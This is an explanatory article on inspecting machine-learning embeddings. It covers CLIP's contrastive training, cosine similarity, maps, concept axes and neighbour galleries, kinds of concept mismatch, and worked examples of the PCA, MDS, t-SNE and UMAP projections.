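# Finding where a model's embeddings disagree with human concepts: interactive maps, concept axes and neighbour galleries, and the limits of 2D projections

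## Embeddings, similarity and the three ways of looking at them

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a machine-learning model uses to represent an item such as a photograph, sentence or song. The model treats two items as alike when their embeddings are similar. Search engines, recommendation systems and image classifiers rely on this notion of likeness, which the model learns in training without anyone specifying it, and which may differ from a user's own. A birdwatcher sorting photographs wants two herons together whatever the background, while the model may place a heron on a lake closer to a duck on the same lake. A mismatch is a difference like this between how the embeddings relate items and how a person's concept relates them. People look for mismatches using maps of the embeddings, axes that represent a concept, and galleries of similar items.

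Embeddings began with words. In *VA + Embeddings STAR*, a survey of 122 visualization approaches that use embeddings, Huang, Witschard and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers turned words into vectors because computing the distance between two vectors is much easier than working out from the words themselves how close their meanings are. Researchers later applied the method to networks, images and other data. A longer vector allows more ways to group items but takes more memory and computation. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) point out in *Embedding Projector* that the individual numbers in a vector typically have no meaning of their own, so an embedding has no column for "heron" in the way a spreadsheet of people might have one for age.

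### From an item to a vector

The network that turns an item into its embedding is called an encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from Google. The encoder splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. For an image, a separate vision network produces a sequence of vectors, at most 280 by default, and a learned linear map converts each to 512 numbers. The sequence then passes through 24 layers of a transformer, a network in which each vector takes in information from all the others. To produce a single vector for the whole item, however many things it contains, the encoder averages the output vectors, maps the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1.

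EmbeddingGemma 2 accepts text, images, audio and video, as does the larger model that Loher, Twu and colleagues (2026) present in *Gemini Embedding 2*. Much of the research on inspecting embeddings uses CLIP, an older and simpler model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both map their inputs into a shared space. An embedding from a model of this kind is called a multi-modal embedding.

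Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them, and trained the two encoders by a contrastive method. At each step the encoders process a batch of N image-caption pairs. Any of the N images could go with any of the N captions, which makes N² possible pairings, of which N are real. Training pulls the embeddings of the real pairs together and pushes the N² − N wrong pairings apart. With their batch size of 32,768, that is more than a billion wrong pairings per step. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

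loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the formula reacts to small differences. The same formula runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and the final loss averages the two. Take a batch of three with τ at 0.07, its starting value in CLIP. If an image has similarity 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other two, the fraction in brackets is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. If all three similarities are 0.1, the fraction falls to a third and the loss rises to 1.10.

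This formula uses only the information about which caption came with which image. Training therefore strengthens whatever helps to tell one caption's image from thousands of others, and a property that captions seldom mention changes the loss very little. The formula also never compares two images, so the similarity between photographs that a gallery relies on is a by-product of matching each photograph to text. EmbeddingGemma 2's loss does include comparisons within each side of the pairs. Schechter Vera and colleagues added them to stop the two sides from drifting into separate regions. (Researchers call a separation between images and text in their shared space a modality gap.) Training also moves EmbeddingGemma 2's embeddings toward Gemini Embedding 2's embeddings of the same items, so a mismatch in that larger model can pass to the smaller one.

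### Measuring likeness

The usual measure of similarity, and the one in CLIP's loss, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the two vectors position by position, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (1, 2, 2), b = (2, 1, 2) and c = (2, −2, 1) each have length 3, because the squares of their components add up to 9.

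- a · b = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89.
- b · c = 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 0.44.
- a · c = 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, which gives 0.

So b is close to a and somewhat similar to c, while a and c are unrelated. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so doubling b to (4, 2, 4) leaves its cosine with a at 0.89, even though the straight-line distance between them grows from 1.41 to 3.61.

Whether direction captures similarity depends on the model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed analytically that for some linear models the cosine is arbitrary. For example, a model might predict what people will watch from the dot product of a viewer's vector and a film's vector. Doubling the first number in every film vector and halving it in every viewer vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, but two films at (1, 1)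 and (1, −1), with cosine 0, move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), with cosine 0.6. CLIP's loss uses the cosine itself, which removes this freedom to rescale, though Steck and colleagues warn that the regularization in deep models can also have unintended effects on cosines.

In one study of text encoders, the choice of similarity measure mattered only when a few directions held much of the variance. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen encoders and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Ten of the encoders spread their variance evenly over many directions, and for these the best alternative improved on cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. For the other nine, where variance was concentrated, the best alternative gained 0.055. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions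 from those nine, cosine recovered most of what it had lost. Most encoders trained for similarity were in the evenly spread group, with at least one exception, E5-Mistral. A quick check is the share of total variance in the single largest dimension, for which Parupudi set the threshold at 1 per cent. The experiment included no image encoders, so anyone working with CLIP needs to run the check on their own embeddings.

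Because CLIP puts images and text in one space, it can classify images by cosine similarity with no further training, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." CLIP embeds these sentences with its text encoder and the photograph with its image encoder, then picks the class whose text has the highest cosine with the image. To get probabilities, it multiplies the cosines by a scale (1/τ in the formula above) and normalizes. If the cosines are 0.28 for "heron", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.20 for "bicycle", "heron" gets 95 per cent at a scale of 100, the maximum that the researchers allowed in training, but 51 per cent at the starting scale of about 14. Changing the scale can therefore make CLIP look much more or less confident without changing the order of the classes, which depends only on the embeddings.

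On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this procedure reached 76.2 per cent accuracy without using the 1.28 million labelled training images. The wording affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and the bare word "crane" fits both. The template alone added 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5.

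However, a wrong answer from a zero-shot classifier doesn't show whether the fault lies in the image embeddings or in the class names. On two datasets, one of flowers and one of satellite photographs, Radford and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on one labelled image per class did better than the zero-shot classifier, using the same image embeddings. The image embeddings separated those classes better than the class names did, so someone who looked only at the zero-shot score might have wrongly concluded that the model could not tell the flowers apart.

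### Map, axis and gallery

Nobody can read 768 numbers for each of ten thousand photographs. Smilkov and colleagues interviewed engineers and researchers at Google about how they worked with embeddings, and the interviewees repeatedly said they wanted to inspect an item's nearest neighbours, see the overall arrangement and its clusters, and find meaningful directions, like the one from "man" to "woman" among word embeddings. A gallery, a map and a concept axis meet these needs respectively, and each discards a different part of the data. We can show how with the three vectors above and a fourth, d = (2, 1, −2), which has cosine 0 with a and with c, and 0.11 with b.

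A map, or projection, is a two-dimensional layout of the embeddings. It shows every item at once, including clusters and outliers, but shows the distances between them less accurately. The crudest map of the four items drops the third number of each. Items b and d then both land on the point (2, 1), although d is the item least similar to b. Item a, the most similar to b, sits off to one side. Real projection methods choose their coordinates more carefully, but two coordinates cannot hold all the information in several hundred. Google's *Embeddings*, a page of exercises built around 10,000 word embeddings, warns that even in three dimensions the closest points in the original space may appear farther apart.

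A concept axis is a line that orders items by their similarity to one concept, or to one concept rather than another. Let c be the embedding of the text "a lake". Then b is at 0.44 on the axis, and a and d are both at 0. These positions are exact cosines, but the axis discards everything except similarity to "a lake", so a and d share a position even though they have nothing in common.

A neighbour gallery shows the actual items nearest to a selected item or query. For item b and two neighbours, it shows a, then c. The viewer sees photographs instead of dots and may notice that they all have the same reeds in the background, which dots alone would not reveal. The gallery omits every item below the cut-off and does not show how the displayed items relate to each other, so it gives no sign that a and c are unrelated.

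A mismatch between embeddings and human concepts is a property of the original high-dimensional embedding space, and a picture is only evidence of it. If b is a heron and d is a bicycle, the model separates them correctly, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, even though the map above makes it look as if the model confuses them. A map can also show a clear gap between herons and ducks when their embeddings barely differ. An axis or gallery computed directly in the original space is better evidence than a map, but it covers only one direction or one neighbourhood, so it can miss mismatches elsewhere.

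It helps to show several views at once and link them, so that selecting points in one highlights the same items in the others. UNH VisLab's *Cross View Brushing* illustrates this with a chain of shops, using a street map and a plot of revenue against operating costs. An analyst who selects the profitable shops in the plot immediately sees where they are on the map. With embeddings, when a user clicks on b in the map, the gallery shows a and c, and the map highlights them. Item d lies directly on top of b but isn't highlighted, so the user can see that the overlap is false.

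### The general tools

The Embedding Projector, a web application that Smilkov and colleagues released in 2016, already had a form of all three views. It draws embeddings in two or three dimensions. Clicking on a point highlights its nearest neighbours and lists them with their distances, under the heading "Nearest points in the original space" in TensorFlow's live version. To build an axis, the user enters two searches. The program averages the embeddings of the items that match each one and uses the difference between the two averages as the direction. On a set of common email phrases, one such axis showed a surprisingly regular relation between phrases that end in a full stop and phrases that end in an exclamation mark. Users can also isolate a cluster and compute a new projection for it alone.

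Clicking on points one at a time is impractical with millions of items, so *WIZMAP* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) labels the map itself. It divides the map into four squares, each of these into four smaller ones, and so on, and extracts the most distinctive words from the texts in each square. For images, it picks the items closest to the centre of the square's embeddings. The labels become finer as the user zooms in. Contour lines show where items are dense, and a search box finds texts by keyword. Summarizing 1.8 million texts took about 55 seconds on a laptop.

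Wang and colleagues describe an imagined researcher who overlays CLIP embeddings of 1.8 million generated images on those of their 1.8 million prompts. The "movie" region has many prompts but few images, so the researcher guesses that the image generator struggles with realistic faces. This is a reasonable starting hypothesis, but the modality gap or the projection could also explain the shortage of images, and the researcher doesn't check the original embedding space.

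Embedding Atlas, an open-source tool from Apple, shows charts of a dataset's other fields beside the map of its embeddings. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the tool on 196,630 wine reviews, with charts of country, price and score. A selection in one chart filters all the others, so choosing France, Italy and the United States leaves 140,732 reviews highlighted. The tool draws up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second. In the demonstration, an imagined analyst colours the map by country, sees clusters and hypothesizes that wines from one region taste alike. But the embeddings come from the text of the reviews, so reviewers who name the same grapes and places would produce the same clusters even if the wines tasted different. Neither this paper nor the one on WizMap includes a user study, so how often people draw sound conclusions with these tools is still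 an open question.

Embedding Atlas labels clusters it finds on the 2D map, and these may not be groups in the embedding itself. *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (Ren, Hohman and Moritz, 2025) describes the method. It starts from the density of points on the finished map, moves uphill from every pixel to the nearest peak, merges peaks that barely stand out, and cuts each region off at a tenth of its maximum density. Ren et al. chose to cluster the map partly because clusters from the original space would overlap on the screen and confuse the viewer. They also state that the result does not faithfully represent clusters in the original data.

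By mid-2026 the project page of Apple's *Embedding Atlas* listed built-in viewers for images and audio as well as text, a wider choice of linked charts, search for items similar to a query or an existing point, and access for AI agents, which can query the data, create charts and capture screenshots. According to the package page for version 0.20.0, users can supply either precomputed embeddings, which the tool projects with UMAP, or precomputed map coordinates with a separate column listing each item's nearest neighbours and their distances. Users choose how to compute these neighbours, and neighbours computed from the map coordinates will match the map but provide no evidence about the embedding.

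## Stating the intended concept and what would count as a mismatch

The imagined users of WizMap and Embedding Atlas look at a map first and then explain what they see. This order makes mistakes likely, because the items in almost any cluster share something that a viewer can name afterwards. A cluster of heron photographs might share a pose, a season or a brand of camera. If each look at the data has an independent 5 per cent chance of turning up a false pattern, ten looks have about a 40 per cent chance of turning up at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes an experiment in which 28 moderately experienced analysts explored samples from a population whose true structure the experimenters knew. The experimenters estimated that over 60 per cent of the analysts' conclusions were spurious.

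Stating an expectation before seeing the data seems to help people interpret it correctly. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, showed crowdworkers scatterplots of data sampled from known relationships, including some misleading samples. Some participants first drew the trend they expected, for example between programmers' income and their free time. They made 21 per cent more correct inferences and 12 per cent fewer false discoveries than participants who gave their view only after seeing the data. The benefit may differ for embedding maps, because their axes have no meaning and viewers have fewer prior beliefs about them.

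For embeddings, the equivalent of the expected trend is a short note saying which things should be alike, what variation to ignore and what result would count against the model. The birdwatcher might write, "Herons should be nearest to other herons whatever the background. It is a mismatch if most of a heron's ten nearest neighbours are not herons but other birds on similar water."

### Ways to state a concept

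The easiest way to state a concept is with a text prompt such as "a photo of a heron", but results can depend heavily on the wording. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports that, with the same image embeddings, its model's average accuracy on three collections of photographs (food, birds and flowers) was 3.26 per cent with inherited templates such as "food : {}." and 42.11 per cent with a plain photo template. Wording matters much less when the classifier relies mostly on labelled examples. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) combined prompts with 128 labelled examples per class to classify signals from optical fibres, and results from its four families of prompts differed by only about 0.08 percentage points.

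Labelled examples can express a concept that is hard to put into words. The usual method, described in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of items that have the concept from those that don't. The classifier finds a vector v and a number b such that a · v + b is positive for embeddings a with the concept and negative for the others. The direction v, called a concept activation vector, represents the concept. This takes more work than writing a prompt. *Explaining Explainability* used 70 images per concept, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) used 100, divided between fitting and validation.

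The examples may share a feature that the user didn't intend. When Nicolson and colleagues built a vector for dark borders in photographs of skin lesions, it responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the examples made the vector more accurate, which suggests that the borders in the original examples were mostly on one side.

The negative examples matter too. For medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures", random negatives gave vectors with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, so the researchers switched to images in which the structures were absent. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the vector for "regular" was now more similar to the one for "irregular" than to any other. The two vectors shared their negatives, so both may have come to represent "vascular structures are visible". High accuracy doesn't rule out such problems. *Overlooked factors in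 concept-based explanations* (2022) learned vectors for 32 concepts from each of two image collections and found that the two vectors for a concept were often dissimilar, although both predicted it well.

An opposing pair, such as "a heron" against "a duck", needs two prompts or two sets of examples. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as feathers and water. But anyone who uses a pair is assuming that more of one means less of the other. A photograph of both birds and a photograph of a bicycle can land at the same point in the middle.

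Software can also propose concepts. *ModalChorus* (2024), a system for inspecting and correcting multi-modal embeddings, captions each image with the BLIP-2 model and extracts key phrases from the captions with the TopicRank algorithm. This takes little of the user's time and can bring up a concept the user had not considered, such as the bridges in images generated in the style of Monet. But it misses any property that the captions omit, and adding more concepts doesn't always help. In *LaVCa* (2025), which describes brain activity with phrases taken from captions, five concepts gave better accuracy than either one or ten.

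Concept lists generated without captions can also include traits that a photograph can't show. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares several methods on photographs of birds and finds that some propose diet or breeding range. Other tools extract groups of image patches with no text, and Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *InterVLS*, warn that this invites subjective interpretation.

It therefore helps to let the user edit the proposals, as El-Assady, Kehlbeck and colleagues do in *Semantic Concept Spaces*. Their program expands seed words from a collection of texts into lists of related words, which the user can change. In their example from US presidential debates, "relief" appears under both "medical" and "taxes", so it does little to distinguish the two concepts. Captions also reflect the captioning model, and *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*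 (2026) argues that the cosine between an image embedding and a concept's text embedding probes the model under inspection more directly. It is therefore reasonable to use captions to suggest concepts and cosines to test them.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Two concepts merge when the embedding mixes items that the user keeps apart. In *ModalChorus*, CLIP's zero-shot classifier recognized only 32.82 per cent of the frogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and confused some with birds of similar colour and outline. A user can measure merging by taking equal numbers of frogs and birds and counting the frogs among each frog's ten nearest neighbours. An average near five means the neighbourhoods don't separate frogs from birds at all. The zero-shot score can't replace this count, because the class names may cause the errors, as they did for the flowers that Radford and colleagues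 tested.

A concept splits when items that belong together lie apart because of a property the user wants to ignore. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models that embed images of tissue, using a robustness index that compares how often an image's 200 nearest neighbours share its cancer type with how often they share its hospital. A score above 1 means that cancer type dominates. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. In all the others, the neighbours depended more on the hospital than on the cancer type.

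*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) instead treated each hospital as a group and computed a silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A high score is a bad sign here because it means the embeddings separate items by hospital. Several clusters within a labelled class don't prove a mismatch by themselves, since a class need not form a single cluster. They count as a mismatch only if the hospital, or something else the user wants to ignore, accounts for the separation.

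Entanglement means that two concepts vary together although the user distinguishes them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied photographs of celebrities in which beards and neckties both occur mostly on men. The concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions, and adding "necktie" to a generated face could also add a moustache. The measurement is the cosine between the two vectors. For a longer list of concepts, Erogullari and colleagues define the orthogonality of concept i as

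Oᵢ = 1 − average of |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)| over all other concepts j

If "necktie" has cosine 0.8 with "beard" and −0.2 with "make-up", its orthogonality is 1 − (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

Nicolson and colleagues used synthetic images of coloured shapes to check that such cosines follow the training data. When colour and shape were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the cosine was slightly positive, and when the two always occurred together, the vectors were almost the same. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosines, so zero isn't the right expectation for every pair. The examples used to fit a vector can also cause entanglement. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a vector fitted to one concept at a time absorbs the contribution of any concept that occurs with it, and estimates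 all the concepts jointly instead. A simpler check is to refit "beard" on a set where neckties are as common among clean-shaven faces as among bearded ones, and see whether the cosine falls.

A concept is missing when the embedding doesn't distinguish items that have it from items that don't. The test is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their embeddings, then measure its accuracy on labelled items held back from training. With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that the concept is missing, or at least that this type of classifier can't find it.

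A multi-modal embedding may represent a concept in images but fail to link it to its name. *ModalChorus* gives the example of Rem, an animated character with short blue hair. When given the prompt "rem rezero", Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, produced some images that looked like realistic photographs and some with purple hair. If genuine pictures of Rem are one another's nearest neighbours but the name is no closer to them than to pictures of other characters, the fault is in the text encoder, since the image encoder already distinguishes Rem.

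Finally, a model can represent each concept well but get their combination wrong. When a user of *ModalChorus* searched a photograph collection for "person and bear", only 40 per cent of the top 50 results were correct, and many of the others showed a bear alone. You can measure this by comparing an image's cosine with the right caption to its cosine with a caption whose parts are swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP gave the right caption the higher cosine 56, 51 and 50 per cent of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50. Yet linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings alone, or on the text embeddings alone, could tell which colour belonged to which object, so both sets of embeddings contain the information but the cosine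 between them doesn't reflect it.

### Telling a bad embedding from a bad statement or a bad label

Any of these mismatches can appear on a map as a few dots of the wrong colour inside a cluster. A badly stated concept or a wrong label can look the same. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a melanoma labelled "nevus" (a mole).

Wrong labels are especially common among the items that look like model failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled from scratch. All 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1 per cent of all the images. These figures imply that about 21 per cent of the mislabelled images were misclassified by all 66, but under 2 per cent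 of the correctly labelled ones were. Only 11 per cent of the failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present. A model's worst failures, collected as evidence against its embedding, may therefore be mostly labelling mistakes.

An analyst can tell the causes of a mismatch apart by changing one thing at a time while keeping the embeddings fixed. Suppose 40 photographs labelled "heron" have unusually low cosine similarities with the text "a heron".

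1. Mix the 40 with ordinary photographs and ask someone to label them all without seeing the old labels or the model's scores. If 18 turn out to be cranes, those labels were wrong. This step comes first because the next one relies on correct labels. Two annotators are better than one, and if they often disagree, the concept itself needs a clearer definition. (Even on ImageNet, two large relabelling projects agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images.)
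2. Restate the concept for the remaining 22, with other wordings and with a vector learned from different herons on varied backgrounds. If 15 now score as high as ordinary herons, the original phrase was at fault.
3. Look up the nearest neighbours of the last seven in the original space. If these are mostly ducks on the same kind of lake, and remain so after the corrections to the labels, the fault is in the embedding.

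A classifier may still separate those seven from the ducks. If it does, the embedding encodes the distinction but cosine similarity gives it too little weight, which still affects galleries and maps built on cosines.

### Concept frustration

A list of well-stated concepts can still lack one that the model uses. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks, but if the traveller goes down towards the Earth's centre, both shrink. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveller adds a third, depth.

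The formal definition compares directions in the embedding space. Two of them, r and l, represent known concepts and come from a model trained to predict those concepts and then to perform a task using only them. A third direction, j, comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The three are frustrated if

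sign(sim(r, l)) ≠ sign(sim(r, j) × sim(l, j))

Suppose the two polar distances have similarity −0.6, and depth has similarity −0.5 with one and −0.4 with the other. The product of depth's two similarities is +0.20, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the three directions are frustrated with a strength of 0.20. A pair's score is the largest such product among the directions in the dictionary that produce this sign mismatch, or 0 if none do.

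The similarity here is not the ordinary cosine. Parisini and colleagues train a separate classifier for the task and take the items on which it is undecided, with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. For each item they compute the gradient g, the direction in which a change to the embedding most affects the classifier's output. They then define

sim(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu × vᵀFv), where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

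so that only differences relevant to the task count. One consequence is that a purely linear classifier could never reveal frustration. Its gradient points the same way for every item, which makes every similarity +1 or −1 and the signs always consistent. The score therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the embedding.

In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, the average score was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the distances. The same score computed with ordinary cosines did not distinguish the two. Even the flat Earth scored well above zero, so a score means little without a baseline.

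Parisini and colleagues also derived how accurate a classifier can be if it sees only the known concepts. In a model where all the relationships are linear and the variation is Gaussian, the best possible accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/U)

where S is the part of the task's variance that the known concepts can predict and U is the rest. If S equals U, the limit is 75 per cent. A hidden concept changes S through its correlations with the known ones, which can reinforce or cancel their own contribution. In 600 synthetic datasets, the model restricted to known concepts averaged 69.9 per cent accuracy when the hidden concepts contradicted the known ones and 71.8 per cent when they were consistent with them. An unrestricted classifier reached about 93.6 per cent in both cases, so the contradiction had not made the task itself harder.

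Two experiments used real data. In the first, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was intensity of sentiment, which rises with both even though they oppose each other. In the second, the task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs embedded with CLIP. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept reduced the average frustration score from 0.045 to 0.005 for the headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for the birds. Both reductions were barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.049), and the accuracy gains of about 8 and 12 percentage points were not significant.

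In both experiments the researchers chose the missing concept because they already knew it formed a contradictory triple. The results support using the score to check whether a proposed concept resolves a contradiction, but finding an unknown concept is harder because the dictionary gives an unnamed direction, and a person has to look at the items that score highest on it and work out what they have in common.

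## Choosing a projection and computing it

After writing down the concept, the birdwatcher can draw a map to see whether the herons lie together. Different methods can produce very different maps from the same embeddings because each loses different information. Principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling (MDS) preserve the overall pattern of distances as well as possible. t-SNE and UMAP preserve each item's nearest neighbours but mostly don't preserve longer distances.

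All four work from distances between embeddings, so for a model like CLIP the distances should agree with cosine similarity. The easiest way to ensure this is to scale every embedding to length 1. The squared straight-line distance between two items is then 2 − 2cos (0.22 for a cosine of 0.89, 2 for a cosine of 0), so an item has the same nearest neighbours by either measure.

### PCA

PCA finds the directions along which the items vary most and uses the top two as the axes of the map. The program

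1. subtracts the average embedding from every item,
2. computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together,
3. finds the matrix's eigenvectors, a set of directions at right angles to each other, and sorts them by the variance of the items along each, and
4. plots every item by its position along the first two.

The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that no linear projection to two dimensions keeps more of the variance than principal component analysis (PCA) or reconstructs the original data more accurately.

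The four vectors from the first section are a = (1, 2, 2), b = (2, 1, 2), c = (2, −2, 1) and d = (2, 1, −2). Dropping the third number put b and d on the same point, although they are 4 apart. PCA finds three directions that account for 54, 44 and 2 per cent of the variance, and the 2D map drops only the last. On this map, a is at (1.78, −1.05), b at (1.29, 0), c at (−0.63, 2.44) and d at (−2.43, −1.40), which puts b and d 3.98 apart. The largest error is between a and b, which are 1.15 apart on the map and 1.41 apart in the original space.

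PCA has almost no settings, gives the same map every time (apart from mirror images), and can place a new photograph on an existing map with the same formula. Its weakness is that real embeddings vary in far more than two directions. De Bodt and colleagues projected 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a language model as 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6 per cent of the variance, so the map leaves out the other 93.4 per cent. The share varies a lot between datasets, and was 49.1 per cent for measurements of gene activity in 23,800 mouse brain cells. De Bodt and colleagues recommend printing each component's share on its axis so that readers can see how much is missing.

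### MDS

Metric MDS starts from a table of the distances between all pairs of items and looks for a flat layout with the same distances. It minimizes the stress,

stress = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the original space, dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map, and the sum runs over all pairs. For the four items above, the map that drops the third number has a stress of 25.6 and the PCA map has a stress of 0.07. An MDS program begins with some layout, moves the points a little in whatever direction lowers the stress, and repeats until the stress stops falling. A simpler variant, classical MDS, has an exact solution, and with straight-line distances this is the PCA map.

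The formula penalizes an error of 0.5 equally whether the true distance is 1 or 10. Most pairs in a large collection are far apart, so the long distances mostly determine the layout, and an item's nearest neighbours have little influence on its position.

A second problem is that distances in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. For random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, about 95 per cent of the pairwise distances fall between 1.36 and 1.46. A flat layout can't keep even four points at equal distances from one another. When de Bodt and colleagues applied MDS to the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, they got a disc in which the populations barely separated. MDS is also slow. The Wikipedia paragraphs form 118 billion pairs, so a collection of that size needs one of the faster approximations.

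### t-SNE, with one step by hand

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours, and then arranges the map so that its own probabilities match. For item i, the probability of picking item j as a neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−Dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Suppose a heron photograph has three neighbours at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The third neighbour is twice as far away as the first (a distance of 2 rather than 1), but its probability is about a twentieth as large.

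The width σ controls how quickly the probabilities fall with distance. The user sets it indirectly through the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours. It equals 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p log₂ p. The heron's perplexity here is 2.0, the same as if it had two equally likely neighbours. Doubling σ would even out the probabilities to 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21 and raise the perplexity to 2.9. The program searches for the σ that gives each item the chosen perplexity, so σ is small where items are crowded and large where they are sparse. This evens out differences in density before the program draws the map.

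Next the program places the items on the plane and computes probabilities from their positions, with a different curve:

q(j|i) = [1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²)] / Σₖ [1/(1 + dᵢₖ²)]

Suppose the heron is currently at (0, 0) on the map and its three neighbours are at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The neighbour at (2, 0) is the nearest to the heron in the embedding space but the farthest from it on the map, so the layout is wrong.

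| Neighbour | Original squared distance | p | Map squared distance | 1/(1 + d²) | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | +0.54 |
| Second | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| Third | 4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.38 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), measures the disagreement between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they match and 0.81 here. Nearly all of it comes from the first neighbour, because a large p with a small q adds a lot to the sum. A small p with a large q adds very little directly, so t-SNE prioritises keeping true neighbours together over keeping all other points out of the neighbourhood.

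To reduce the divergence, the program moves the heron towards neighbours with a positive p − q and away from those with a negative one:

move = Σⱼ (p − q) × 1/(1 + d²) × (position of j − position of the heron)

The first neighbour pulls the heron 0.22 to the right, the third pushes it another 0.19 to the right, and the second pushes it 0.08 down. At its new position, (0.41, −0.08), the map probabilities are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32, and the divergence has dropped from 0.81 to 0.48. Unlike this example, the full method averages p(j|i) with p(i|j), normalizes over all pairs of items at once, and moves every item in each round. A run takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

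The curve 1/(1 + d²) falls more slowly than the exponential, which stretches the map. In the original space, the three neighbours are at distances 1, 1.4 and 2. If the first neighbour is at distance 1 on the map, the other two must be at 2.1 and 6.3 for the map probabilities to equal 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The stretching leaves room for clusters that would otherwise crowd together in the middle, but it can also turn a modest difference between embeddings into a wide gap on a t-SNE map.

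### UMAP

Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville released UMAP in 2018. It begins by finding each item's k nearest neighbours, where k is the user's main setting, and gives each neighbour a weight:

weight = exp(−(D − ρ)/σ)

Here ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the program picks σ so that the weights add up to log₂ k. For the heron's three neighbours, at distances 1, 1.41 and 2, the weights are 1, 0.44 and 0.14. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, even when it is far away, so an isolated item still has a strong link to its nearest neighbour. Items outside the k nearest neighbours get a weight of 0.

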